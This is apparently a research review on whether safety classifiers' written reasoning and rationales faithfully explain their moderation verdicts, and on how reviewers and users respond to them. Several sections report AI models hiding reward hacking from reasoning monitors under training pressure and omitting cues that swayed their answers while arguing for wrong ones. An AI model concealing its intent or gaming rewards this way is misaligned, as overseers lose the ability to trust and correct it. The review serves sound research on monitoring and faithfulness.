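Sreedhar and colleagues found a different pattern with the smaller Gemma-3-4B. Reasoning raised its score on the standard tests from 0.807 to 0.830, but raised its average on the custom policies only from 0.831 to 0.834. With reasoning, it did better on CoSA but worse on DynaGuardrail, where its score for the ban on tax advice fell from 0.874 to 0.745. They say that reasoning helps particularly with custom policies, but their figures support this only for Llama.

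The tests differ in how much of the policy a model has to read. WildGuard, an older classifier that doesn't take a policy as input, averaged 0.832 on the standard tests, the same as the label-only Llama. On the custom policies it averaged 0.688, while Llama averaged 0.845. The two have different base models, so the comparison is rough, but a general sense of harm is evidently enough for the standard tests and not for the custom policies. LeanGuard also did well without a policy on many of the same standard tests. Na didn't test custom policies, so LeanGuard's results conflict less with those of Sreedhar and colleagues than they seem to.

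Applying a custom policy doesn't always require written reasoning. Zentropi's CoPE models do it without any, and DynaGuard-8B scored 79.4 with reasoning and 79.6 without it on a set of unfamiliar policies that researchers at the American bank Capital One put together.

### When reasoning overturns the first verdict

The Capital One researchers also measured how often reasoning changes a verdict. *AdaGuard* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that decides for each rule whether to reason before giving a verdict. It is a different system from the classifier of the same name for AI agents' records. During training, whenever the model chose to reason about a rule, the researchers also had it judge the same content without reasoning. They gave the largest reward when reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and the heaviest penalty when it changed a right verdict to a wrong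 one.

By the end of training, reasoning in a version based on Google's Gemma4-E4B corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of these cases and made a correct one wrong in about 17%. For a version based on NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-4B, the figures were 20% and 18%. The two ways of judging disagreed in roughly two cases out of five. Some of these disagreements are probably noise, since the researchers didn't subtract the changes that would occur on an identical rerun. Even so, it would be hard to argue that this model's verdict is always fixed before it reasons.

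The model itself had picked out these cases as difficult, which probably explains much of the contrast with Na's 5%. The researchers rated difficulty by how often three models agreed on the verdict. Reasoning made little difference on easy rules, but on hard ones it raised the fully trained Nemotron model's F1 from 21.8 to 44.9.

Moderation datasets consist mostly of easy cases, so an average can hide such effects. A classifier that Sreedhar and colleagues trained got 85% of the WildGuardMix examples right on all four attempts. If Na's data had a similar mix and all his changed verdicts fell in the hardest 15%, new reasoning would have changed about a third of the verdicts on those hard examples.

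If a verdict can be read early, this shows only that the model already has enough information for a good guess. That is a strong argument for using a cheaper classifier on easy content. But the reasoning might still have overturned the guess if it had found an exception. To check, a researcher would have to record the early reading and the final verdict for each post, find the posts where they differ, and see which was right.

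Even a reversal doesn't prove that the stated reason caused it. Writing a few hundred words gives a model more computation, which might help regardless of what the words say. Replacing the reasoning with unrelated text would separate the two effects, but neither Na nor Sreedhar and colleagues tried this.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports a related experiment on guards that warn AI agents about the consequences of their actions. Replacing a guard's explanations with irrelevant text raised the agent's safety score by 3.46 points and lowered its task completion by 10.49 points. The agent seems to have become more cautious without a relevant reason. The experiment tested how an agent responds to a guard's explanations, so it doesn't show how a classifier uses its own.

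### Whether asking for a rationale makes a model more careful

OpenAI claims in its guide that requiring a rationale makes gpt-oss-safeguard reason more carefully. This could be true even though the rationale comes after the label, because the request is part of the prompt, which the model reads before starting its chain of thought. But OpenAI gives no figures to support the claim.

Some general-purpose models benefit from a request to think step by step. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the request raised GPT-4o's average F1 from 73.7 to 78.6, but GPT-4's only from 79.6 to 79.9. Without the request, these models answered directly. gpt-oss-safeguard writes a chain of thought even when the operator wants a single digit, so also asking it for a rationale probably adds less.

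If "more carefully" means at greater length, the available evidence points the other way. Kazemi Rad and colleagues ran gpt-oss-safeguard-20b at all three levels of reasoning effort. These are their results on the unfamiliar policies:

| Reasoning effort | Average output, tokens | Average time, seconds | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 199 | 8 | 86.7 |
| Medium | 570 | 22 | 86.6 |
| High | 1,600 | 63 | 77.7 |

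Medium effort nearly tripled the output without improving the verdicts, and high effort made them much worse. The drop may have a technical cause, such as an output limit that cut off some answers before the verdict. OpenAI's guide warns operators to leave plenty of room for the model's output.

This doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, because changing the effort setting isn't the same as asking for a rationale. An operator could test the claim directly by running the same labelled posts in the guide's one-digit format and its rationale format, with the same policy and effort setting. Running each format several times would show how many of the changed verdicts are noise. Hard posts should make up a good part of the sample, since any benefit from more careful reasoning is most likely to appear there.

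## Influences that a rationale leaves out

Written reasoning can help produce a verdict and still leave out something that influenced it. Suppose two people post the same insult on the forum, one in standard English and one in a dialect. The classifier removes only the dialect post and cites rule 4. A moderator who checks that removal will find nothing wrong, because the post does break the rule. But the classifier removed this post and not the other because of the dialect, and the rationale doesn't mention that.

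Researchers have mostly studied such omissions in general reasoning models that answer exam questions. Their findings only partly apply to safety classifiers, although some of these classifiers are built from the same models.

### The hint experiment

In a hint experiment, researchers plant an influence themselves, so they know what a full explanation ought to mention. They ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask again with a cue that points to a different option, and if the model switches to that option, they check whether its reasoning mentions the cue:

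mention rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the cue ÷ all answers that switched to the cue's option

If 100 answers switch and the reasoning for 25 of them mentions the cue, the rate is 25%. Answers that stay the same don't count, because the cue may have had no effect on them.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they either attributed an answer to an authority figure or showed the model worked examples whose answers followed a positional pattern. These cues changed models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the explanations omitted the cues.

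Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Some prompts included a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, and others had the answer hidden in made-up metadata. Another included a statement that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. For the kind of cue that included unauthorised access, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for DeepSeek. The texts that left out the cue were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

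Anthropic then trained Claude to make better use of its reasoning on hard mathematics and coding problems. Claude mentioned the cues more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that the cues suggested. The models learned to do this in over 99% of cases, but in most test scenarios they mentioned the cue less than 2% of the time. They often argued for the wrong answer instead.

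The text a safety classifier reviews can contain the same kind of cue. For example, a user might end a post with "a moderator has already approved this". If that sentence leads the classifier to allow the post, a rationale that cites only the exception in rule 4 omits what changed the verdict.

Anthropic points out that its questions were too easy to require written reasoning, and that on harder tasks a model may have to mention what it relied on. The standard moderation tests probably don't require written reasoning either, since LeanGuard does well on them without it, but applying an unusual policy with several exceptions may.

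### The reasoning mentions more than the answer

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of cue. The rate at which models mentioned the cue ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did.

The results depend on how the texts are graded, so the higher rates don't necessarily mean that models have become more open since 2025. Young reports that three methods of grading the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Agreement between graders was as low as a kappa of 0.06, barely better than chance, on cues that invite the model to agree with the user.

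It also matters which text the researchers read. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning with the visible answer in 10,506 cases where a cue had influenced the model. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives these results:

| Where the model mentioned the cue | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the reasoning and the answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Only in the reasoning | 5,820 | 55.4% |
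| Only in the answer | 48 | 0.5% |
| In neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

Young found a similar gap across 12 models. A keyword search detected the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6% of the answers. One of the models was gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI used to make the larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard.

A keyword search probably overstates how often the models report being influenced. For example, "the professor suggests A, but I should check" contains the keyword but does not say that the professor influenced the answer. OpenAI's later training on policy labelling may also have changed how the safeguard model writes. Still, a one-sentence rationale is more like the visible answer than the reasoning, so an operator who logs only the rationale would keep the text that is less likely to mention an outside influence.

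### The case against treating chain of thought as an explanation

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, conclude that chain of thought is "neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability". It isn't sufficient because a reader can have the whole text and still get a wrong picture of what drove the answer. Hint experiments directly support this point. Nor is it necessary, because researchers can also study a model by changing its inputs or internal activations, without any written reasoning.

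Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers about chain of thought and found that about a quarter explicitly treated it as a way to interpret models. They support its continued use because it helps a model communicate, but they propose that nobody rely on it without further verification. They also propose that researchers test faithfulness in terms of the decisions people make with the text, and that they develop causal tests. One such test is activation patching, which copies internal activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes.

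*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that on 100 questions without a cue, 58% of the responses contained at least one consequential step, meaning one that mattered to the outcome. With a cue, only 15% did, and the share of steps that were consequential fell from 5.0% to 1.4%. So when a cue supplies the answer, most of the reasoning may make no difference to the outcome, although it can look much like reasoning that does.

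### Incomplete or unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, accept that models leave out cues but deny that this alone makes an explanation unfaithful. A language model carries out many computations in parallel, while text presents one thing at a time, so any explanation must leave some things out. An explanation that gives only some of the real factors is incomplete, but calling it unfaithful requires showing that the factors it does give don't match what the model did.

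Zaman and Srivastava ran the hint experiment on three small models and three sets of questions. The cue was a professor's opinion, metadata, or black squares marking an option. In every combination, where the cue had changed the answer, at least 80% of the texts did not mention it. They then ran two other tests on those texts.

First, they replaced the entire reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. The answer changed for more than 20% of the texts in many settings, and for 60% with Llama-3.2-3B and the black squares. Second, they made the model unlearn one step of its reasoning at a time. For Llama-3.2-3B, unlearning at least one of the steps changed the answer for at least half of the texts they could test.

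These results are consistent with the hint experiments because the tests measure different things. The dots and unlearning tests show whether the stated reasoning contributed to the answer, and reasoning that contributed can still omit another influence.

Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether a model would mention the cue if it had more chances. They sampled each question 128 times and estimated the probability that at least one of k explanations mentions the cue:

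faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here n is the number of samples that switched to the cue's answer, c is the number of those that mention the cue, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 10 explanations mention the cue and someone reads 5 of the 10, the probability of seeing at least one mention is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

Gemma-3-4B reached almost 90% at 16 explanations with the professor's opinion, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. Extra explanations hardly helped with the metadata and the black squares. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that many explanations are merely incomplete.

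That is possible, but the rise is partly arithmetic. A model that mentioned the cue at random 13% of the time would mention it at least once in 16 tries about 89% of the time. A model that almost never mentioned it would have a flat curve. Moderators normally read one rationale per post, so the rate for a single rationale matters most to them. The finding is more useful to an auditor, because running a disputed decision 16 times might reveal an influence that most of the rationales omit.

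### How a cue can work through the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava's strongest evidence comes from separating two routes by which a cue can affect the answer. The cue may act directly, or it may change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. To tell these apart, they combined questions and reasoning from different runs. With p as the probability of the cue's answer:

direct effect = p(question with cue, original reasoning) − p(question without cue, original reasoning)

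indirect effect = p(question without cue, reasoning written with cue) − p(question without cue, original reasoning)

In the test for the indirect effect, the model doesn't receive the cue, only reasoning that an earlier run generated in response to the cue without mentioning it. With the professor's opinion as the cue, the indirect effect was statistically significant for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect for metadata, which directly gives the answer, but generally smaller for the black squares.

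Reasoning that omits a cue can therefore still help produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava take this to mean that it isn't purely a post-hoc rationalisation. However, their automatic judge was poor at detecting mentions of the cue. Only 36% of the texts it marked as mentioning the cue did so, and it missed 69% of the texts that did. They repeated the dots and unlearning tests on texts without any cue words and reached the same conclusions.

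Bias can affect a moderation decision indirectly, through the written reasoning. For example, a post's dialect might lead a classifier to describe the post as hostile, and that description might lead it to remove the post. The reasoning would then have produced the verdict, but the user could not tell from it that the dialect mattered.

An experiment by Petrova and Burden, in *Faithful to the Persona, Unfaithful to the Decision*, comes closer to what a policy-reading classifier does. They told models to maximise profit and asked for product recommendations, where some of the products were harmful. The models' reasoning visibly weighed safety against profit. In Gemma-3-12B, Petrova and Burden traced the decision mainly to a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to the persona set by the prompt. Changing the content of the reasoning moved the outcome about two-thirds as much as changing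 the system prompt.

The reasoning thus had a substantial effect, but an apparently careful trade-off often led to the conclusion that the prompt had encouraged. Petrova and Burden don't regard this as deception, since the text expresses the values that the prompt supplied. A moderation policy is also part of the system prompt, and the operator wants it to influence decisions. The problem comes from instructions outside the policy's rules. If the prompt describes the classifier as "a strict moderator", that phrase might change the decision in a close case while the rationale mentions only rule 4.

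### What explanations still help people predict

Hint experiments become less informative as models improve, because better models are harder to mislead, so researchers have fewer switched answers to study. Mayne and colleagues therefore used ordinary cases, such as medical records, in their prediction test. Explanations produced 11% to 37% of the possible improvement in that test, a gain of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points in raw accuracy. Mayne and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they gave the predictors the chain of thought instead of the explanation.

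Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, since nobody can perfectly predict a model that answers inconsistently. For Qwen3-32B, someone who knew its most likely answer to every question would have scored 77.8% on this measure, compared with 35.6% for predictors who read its explanations. For Gemma-3-27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Because of this inconsistency, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that results from a single run should not be considered definitive in any faithfulness test.

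On average, explanations produced 42.8% of the possible improvement for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for moral dilemmas. Disputed moderation cases often depend on judgments about harm and intent, so they may be more like the dilemmas.

Mayne and colleagues also asked which details tend to make an explanation seriously misleading. In predictions of a person's income, changes in education level raised the risk of a seriously misleading explanation by roughly half, while changes in sex, race or age made almost no difference. They conclude that models mostly struggle to put the relevant factors into words and aren't covering up social bias. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out hidden bias in other tasks, because if a model hardly uses a person's sex to predict income, its explanation has little to leave out.

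These are also averages over thousands of questions. They support using explanations to learn how a model tends to behave, but they give much less assurance about the explanation of any one decision, which is what matters to a user who appeals.

### Removing the concepts behind an answer

A test from September 2026 looks inside the model instead of comparing texts. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, had five small models answer questions from four datasets both directly and after reasoning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into many separate features, which they treat as concepts. They identified the concepts that were active in both runs, removed them from the direct run and measured the effect:

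Δp = probability of the answer before removal − probability after removal

A large Δp means the answer depends on concepts that are also active after the model reasons. A value near zero suggests the reasoning may be a rationalisation. As a control, Wang and colleagues removed the same number of other concepts, chosen at random. This barely changed the probability, while removing the shared concepts had close to the largest effect possible from removing that many. The effect was usually strongest in the middle-to-late layers of the network.

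Overlap between the two runs was a poor predictor of the size of the effect. Of the cases with above-median overlap, 54% also had an above-median effect, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Reasoning can therefore involve the same concepts as the direct answer even when those concepts contribute little to that answer.

This evidence partly supports the defenders of chain of thought, since the models' answers did depend on concepts that were also active after reasoning. But the test doesn't establish that those concepts appear in the written reasoning. When one model answered a question about the decline of Chinese folk art, some of the concepts that affected its answer matched what it wrote, but others never appeared in its reasoning. Similarly, a concept such as "informal writing" might affect a classifier's verdict and be visible to a researcher with access to the model's activations,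 yet be absent from the rationale.

### When training penalises what a model writes

If models are trained to write better reasoning by penalising bad reasons, they can avoid the penalty by leaving those reasons out. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" made it hide its intent without stopping most of the misbehaviour. OpenAI therefore recommends against strong training pressure on the chain of thought.

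Google saw a similar effect by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, the model used hacking-related terms 61% less often, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks it carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

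If the number of hacks grew in line with those signs, 1,000 hacks at the start would have become 1,260. The number not mentioned in the reasoning would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459. A monitor that searched the reasoning for mentions of hacking would nevertheless have shown a clear improvement.

This was a small run and not part of any production model, but Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty was no longer based on the model's thoughts. Talk of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the pressure on the text caused the drop. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Google as saying that it avoids training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning.

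An operator who rewards rationales for reading well may create the same problem. Suppose the forum's classifier removes a post that does dehumanise refugees, and a grader compares two rationales. The first is that the post calls refugees vermin, which rule 4 forbids. The second adds that the user's slang made the post seem more hostile. The grader would probably mark the second down because rule 4 doesn't mention slang, even though that rationale would be more informative if the slang did affect the verdict. Training on such grades teaches the classifier to leave slang out of its rationales. It doesn't teach the classifier to disregard slang when judging posts, particularly if the people who labelled the training posts were influenced by slang too.

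The effect could be much smaller for moderation rationales, which neither OpenAI nor Google tested, because a general grade for clarity puts less direct pressure on the model than a penalty for admitting to a hack. An operator can check by measuring how often irrelevant details change the verdict before and after training. If the rationales improve but that rate stays the same, the training has improved only the writing.

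### Dialect, identity and politics in moderation

To find unstated bias in moderation, researchers have to show both that an irrelevant feature changes the verdict and that the rationale doesn't mention that feature. So far, the evidence for these two points comes mostly from separate studies.

There is good reason to expect that mentions of groups, dialect and writing style influence some decisions without appearing in the rationale. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) reviews research showing that hate-speech classifiers over-moderate neutral statements that mention groups such as women. It also cites work by Sap and colleagues, who found that features of African American English correlate more strongly with hate speech than features of what they call White-aligned English. A classifier trained on such data could learn to treat the dialect as a warning sign. Individual writing styles can mislead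 a classifier in the same way. In one hate-speech dataset, one person had written 70% of the sexist tweets and another had written 90% of the racist ones.

*Who Speaks Matters* (2024) found related weaknesses in large language models. The experiment added explicit or implicit markers of the speaker's ethnicity to a text and checked whether the model's verdict on hate speech flipped. The paper reports that the models were brittle, especially with dialects, and advises caution in using them for moderation. The experiment tested the verdicts, not the reasons given for them.

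The best evidence on the second point comes from other kinds of decisions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin et al., 2026) presents an automated search for biases that models don't state. A language model proposes features that might matter in a given task. The system then flags each feature that has a statistically significant effect on the decisions but that the chain of thought doesn't cite as a justification.

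Arcuschin and colleagues ran this search on seven models that made decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. They found the gender, race, religion and ethnicity biases that earlier researchers had identified by hand, as well as new ones, including biases based on Spanish fluency, English proficiency and the formality of the writing. English proficiency and formality are particularly relevant to moderation because a classifier can detect both in almost any post.

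The same method would work for a safety classifier. An operator could take posts near the boundary of a rule and rewrite each one in another dialect, or replace the group it mentions with another group that the rule protects equally. To test for political bias, the operator could change only the party named in the author's profile. The operator would also have to run the classifier on each original post several times, to measure how often its verdicts change by chance and subtract that rate from the results.

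Rationales should be read differently from the chains of thought in a hint experiment, because few would openly cite the author's dialect or party. The policy gives the classifier no reason to mention them. Stronger evidence of influence would be a change in how the rationale describes the same content. If it calls a remark "sarcastic criticism" when the author supports one party and "a hostile attack" when the author supports the other, the author's party has affected the rationale even though neither version mentions it.

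## What reasons do for reviewers and users

A rationale that omits something important may still be worth showing if it helps its readers make better decisions. On the forum, those readers are the moderators who review the classifier's verdicts, the users whose posts are removed and the person who writes the rules. Researchers have run many experiments on reviewers, though few with working moderators. They have studied users mostly through records of what people post after a removal, and have barely studied policy writers.

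The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) says the main purpose of explanations is to help moderators judge faster, more accurately and more consistently. It also predicts that models will save moderators effort by highlighting the relevant policy clauses.

### How a reason can hide a mistake

Suppose a moderator reviews the removal of the post about the man on the bus. If she sees only the verdict, she has to read the post to find out what is wrong with it, and she will probably notice that the user was objecting to the insult. If she also sees the rationale "The post describes refugees as vermin, which denies their humanity", she may only check that the word "vermin" appears in the post and wrongly approve the removal.

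Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier research found that people given long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without closely checking their accuracy or logic.

Average accuracy can hide reviewers' overreliance on a classifier. Suppose the classifier is right about 90 of 100 posts. Reviewers who see only its verdicts uphold 84 of the correct ones and overturn 7 of the 10 mistakes, so they get 91 posts right. Reviewers who also see reasons uphold 89 and overturn 3, so they get 92 right. The second group is one point more accurate but catches fewer than half as many of the classifier's mistakes.

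A good test compares reviewers who get a verdict and a reason with reviewers who get only the verdict, and scores both groups separately on correct and incorrect verdicts. Many experiments have no verdict-only group, so they can't separate the effect of the reason from the effect of knowing what the AI decided.

### Professional moderators at Snapchat

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) came closest to testing a policy citation alone on the people who would use it. Twenty-five experienced Snapchat moderators each judged 2,400 posts. They saw a third of the posts with no explanation, a third with the text of the rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with certain words highlighted and labelled. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, the labels would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

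Showing the rule made no difference to speed (estimated effect: 0.02 seconds). The highlights saved 1.34 seconds per post (7.4% of the 18.14-second average), or about 22 minutes over 1,000 posts. In a survey afterwards, 84% of the moderators preferred the highlights. Most said they looked at the rule text only when in doubt, and 12% ignored it.

Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even for the fifth of the posts to which the researchers had deliberately attached wrong explanations. One post read "Women like me are scum? Shut up", and the correct highlights marked "Shut up" as disagreement with the insult. The wrong version omitted that mark, much as the forum's rationale omits the user's condemnation. The moderators still judged acceptable posts of this kind about as accurately as they did without help.

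This is the best evidence that experienced moderators can resist a bad explanation, but the explanations were unlike a classifier's rationale. The researchers adapted them from human annotations, because the best available model for generating them had an F1 of only 53%. They were also highlights, which mark text without giving reasons for a verdict. A moderator who knows the policy by heart might ignore a misplaced highlight and still find a fluent paragraph convincing.

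### Persuasive reasons for either label

*Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (Wang, Hee and colleagues, 2023) tested such paragraphs on 2,400 crowdworkers in the United States. For each of 100 tweets, GPT-3 wrote one explanation of why the tweet was hateful and another of why it was not, so one of the two always argued for the wrong label. The crowdworkers rated the tweets from 1 (not hateful) to 5 (hateful).

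| Reason shown | Average rating, non-hateful tweets | Average rating, hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.16 | 3.96 |
| Short, for "hateful" | 3.64 | 3.94 |
| Short, for "not hateful" | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Both short reasons | 3.14 | 3.97 |
| Step by step, for "hateful" | 3.25 | 4.39 |
| Step by step, for "not hateful" | 2.69 | 3.81 |
| Both step-by-step reasons | 3.13 | 4.11 |

A short reason for the wrong label moved the average rating by 0.4 to 0.5 points in the wrong direction. Step-by-step reasons for the wrong label had a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Wang, Hee and colleagues suggest the longer arguments seemed unsound. The study's ratings don't fit that explanation very well, because crowdworkers scored the step-by-step defences of hateful tweets as sounder than the short ones (2.88 against 2.35).

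The paper's headline result is that explanations caused people to misclassify roughly 20% of tweets. This figure probably overstates the effect, because it compares the majority label of three people who saw an explanation with that of three other people who saw none, and two such groups would sometimes disagree even if neither saw an explanation. The dataset's original annotators had already disagreed on half of the tweets. The shifts in average ratings are better evidence. But the explanations typically included the label as well as an argument for it, and no group saw the label alone, so the label itself may have caused some of the shift.

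### Experiments with newer models

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to judge whether someone earned more than a certain income or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. Most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, while a verdict-only group saw just the prediction.

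The explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. People who saw neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction, and exploratory results suggest that reliance rose at least as much on wrong predictions as on right ones. Reliance rose even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which gave them some chance to notice when the AI was unreliable. The most persuasive style didn't increase reliance further, so making the language less persuasive may not prevent overreliance.

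*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used a task closer to moderation. Raters saw different parts of an AI fact-checker's output while checking whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. The results cover 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence.

When the fact-checker was right, raters who saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict were correct 86% of the time, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, who were correct 61.5% of the time. Raters who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse in those cases. This suggests that the reasoning added to overreliance, though Jain and colleagues compared each group only with unaided raters. Adding a confidence score to the verdict also caused overreliance, even without the reasoning.

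Search results and quotations, with no reasoning or verdict, worked best. They raised raters' accuracy to 79.3% where the fact-checker was right. Where it was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, not significantly different from that of unaided raters. The forum equivalent would be to show the moderator rule 4 and the relevant sentence of the post and let her decide. But the benefit may not last. As the raters gained practice, their unaided accuracy improved, until the evidence no longer helped and the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate.

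*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), by contrast, found that explanations helped people both accept an AI's correct answers and reject its wrong ones. The study used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right and recovered from 27.5% of its errors. With a model-written explanation, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%.

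The difference probably arises because an LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to check an argument about it. Someone who reads that a student will fail because of his absences cannot check the claim. Moderation falls in between. A reader can see the flaw in the forum's rationale from the bus post and rule 4, but might not recognise a coded slur from the post and the policy alone.

Visible flaws in an explanation can help too. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. This gives operators a reason to be careful with training like ConsisGuard's, because reviewers lose a warning sign if a classifier's rationales become more consistent but its verdicts don't improve.

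The reader's experience with AI also affects how they respond to explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants chose an answer before seeing the AI's suggestion. When their choice was right and the suggestion was wrong, text explanations led people without AI experience to switch 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience.

*Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026) reports on a working review process for AI-made video ads. Five reviewers accepted 75% of an AI judge's findings about errors in how the product looked, although only 46% of such findings matched labels that people had assigned without seeing the findings. On 39 ads, reviewers who saw the findings marked the product as wrong in 61% of scenes, compared with 29% for reviewers who did not. Some of the extra marks may be real defects that people had missed, but the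 75% acceptance rate is still a poor measure of the judge's accuracy.

### Arguments on both sides

In the GPT-3 experiment, people who saw a reason for each label gave nearly the same ratings as people who saw no reason. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea with a current legal task. They asked 450 people in Germany to report illegal posts on a mock social network and choose the provision of German law that each post broke. One group got a single provision suggested by AI with a short rationale, another got AI arguments for and against several provisions, and a third got no help. Each person in the first two groups received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on another.

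When the advice was wrong, 46% of people with a single suggestion chose the correct provision, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments on both sides. When the advice was right, those with a single suggestion did slightly but not significantly better (86.7% against 82.0%), and their median decision took 204 seconds instead of 236. A forum that mainly wants moderators to catch errors would probably accept the extra half-minute, but a platform with millions of cases might not.

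Wrong suggestions were most damaging when they named a provision closely related to the right one. A classifier that cites a neighbouring policy rule is therefore more likely to mislead a reviewer than one that cites an irrelevant rule. Showing both sides didn't improve the reasons people wrote in their own reports.

Readers may not finish both arguments. When GPT-3 wrote step-by-step reasons for both labels, the pair averaged 173 words, and 69 of 300 crowdworkers didn't scroll down to read them all. Jain and colleagues found that a debate between two full AI outputs avoided overreliance but didn't help when the fact-checker was right. Raters may have ignored the debate.

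### Whether naming the rule helps a reviewer

None of these experiments isolates the effect of citing a specific rule. Calabrese and colleagues showed moderators the rule without explaining how the post broke it, while Sekwenz and colleagues always combined the suggested provision with a rationale. To find out what the citation adds, researchers would need four groups who see the same verdicts:

- the verdict alone
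- the verdict and "rule 4"
- the verdict and a general reason, such as that the post dehumanises refugees
- the verdict, the rule and the reason

The test should include wrong verdicts that cite a plausible neighbouring rule, since those seem the hardest to catch.

The citation may help new moderators most. The Snapchat moderators knew their policy well, and when the researchers asked what made them unsure in their regular work, they named slang, unfamiliar words and symbols, and missing cultural context. A rationale that explains a coded slur would help with that problem, but a rule number would not. A volunteer on a small forum, or a moderator whose policy changed last week, might find the rule number more useful.

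### Users who lose a post

Users often don't know what they did wrong. In *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver, Appling and colleagues (2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after moderators had removed one of their posts. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, and 37% didn't understand it. Those who had received an explanation or read the community's guidelines were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. Someone who works in moderation, interviewed for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), complained that TikTok doesn't tell users which rule they have broken.

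Explanations also seem to affect what people do next. *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert, 2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that users who received explanations had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots. *Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes a newer analysis of about 10,000 Reddit users by Guohou Shan and Liangfei Qiu. People broke fewer rules after a removal, and the drop was larger when they received an explanation or a guideline.

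These studies are observational, so part of the effect may come from which users moderators choose to write to. A moderator is probably more likely to explain a removal to a user who made an honest mistake than to a spammer, and the user who made the mistake would behave better afterwards with or without the message.

Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, studied 11.8 million removal notices on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. Users were more likely to keep posting without further violations after a notice from a bot than after one from a human moderator. But bots and people handle different cases. About 55% of the bots' notices concerned account problems, such as an account being too new, compared with 15% of those from moderators' personal accounts. The bots' advantage remained within each type of violation, but bots may still get the clearer cases. Every user in the data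 received an explanation, so the study can't show whether explaining is better than saying nothing.

The results suggest that the kind of explanation matters. Longer messages were associated with more repeat violations, especially after harmful posts, while messages with more causal explanation were associated with fewer. Messages that gave reasons seemed to work best for formatting mistakes, where the rule is clear and the user can fix the problem. Most users had no repeat violations, so this measure depends on a small minority.

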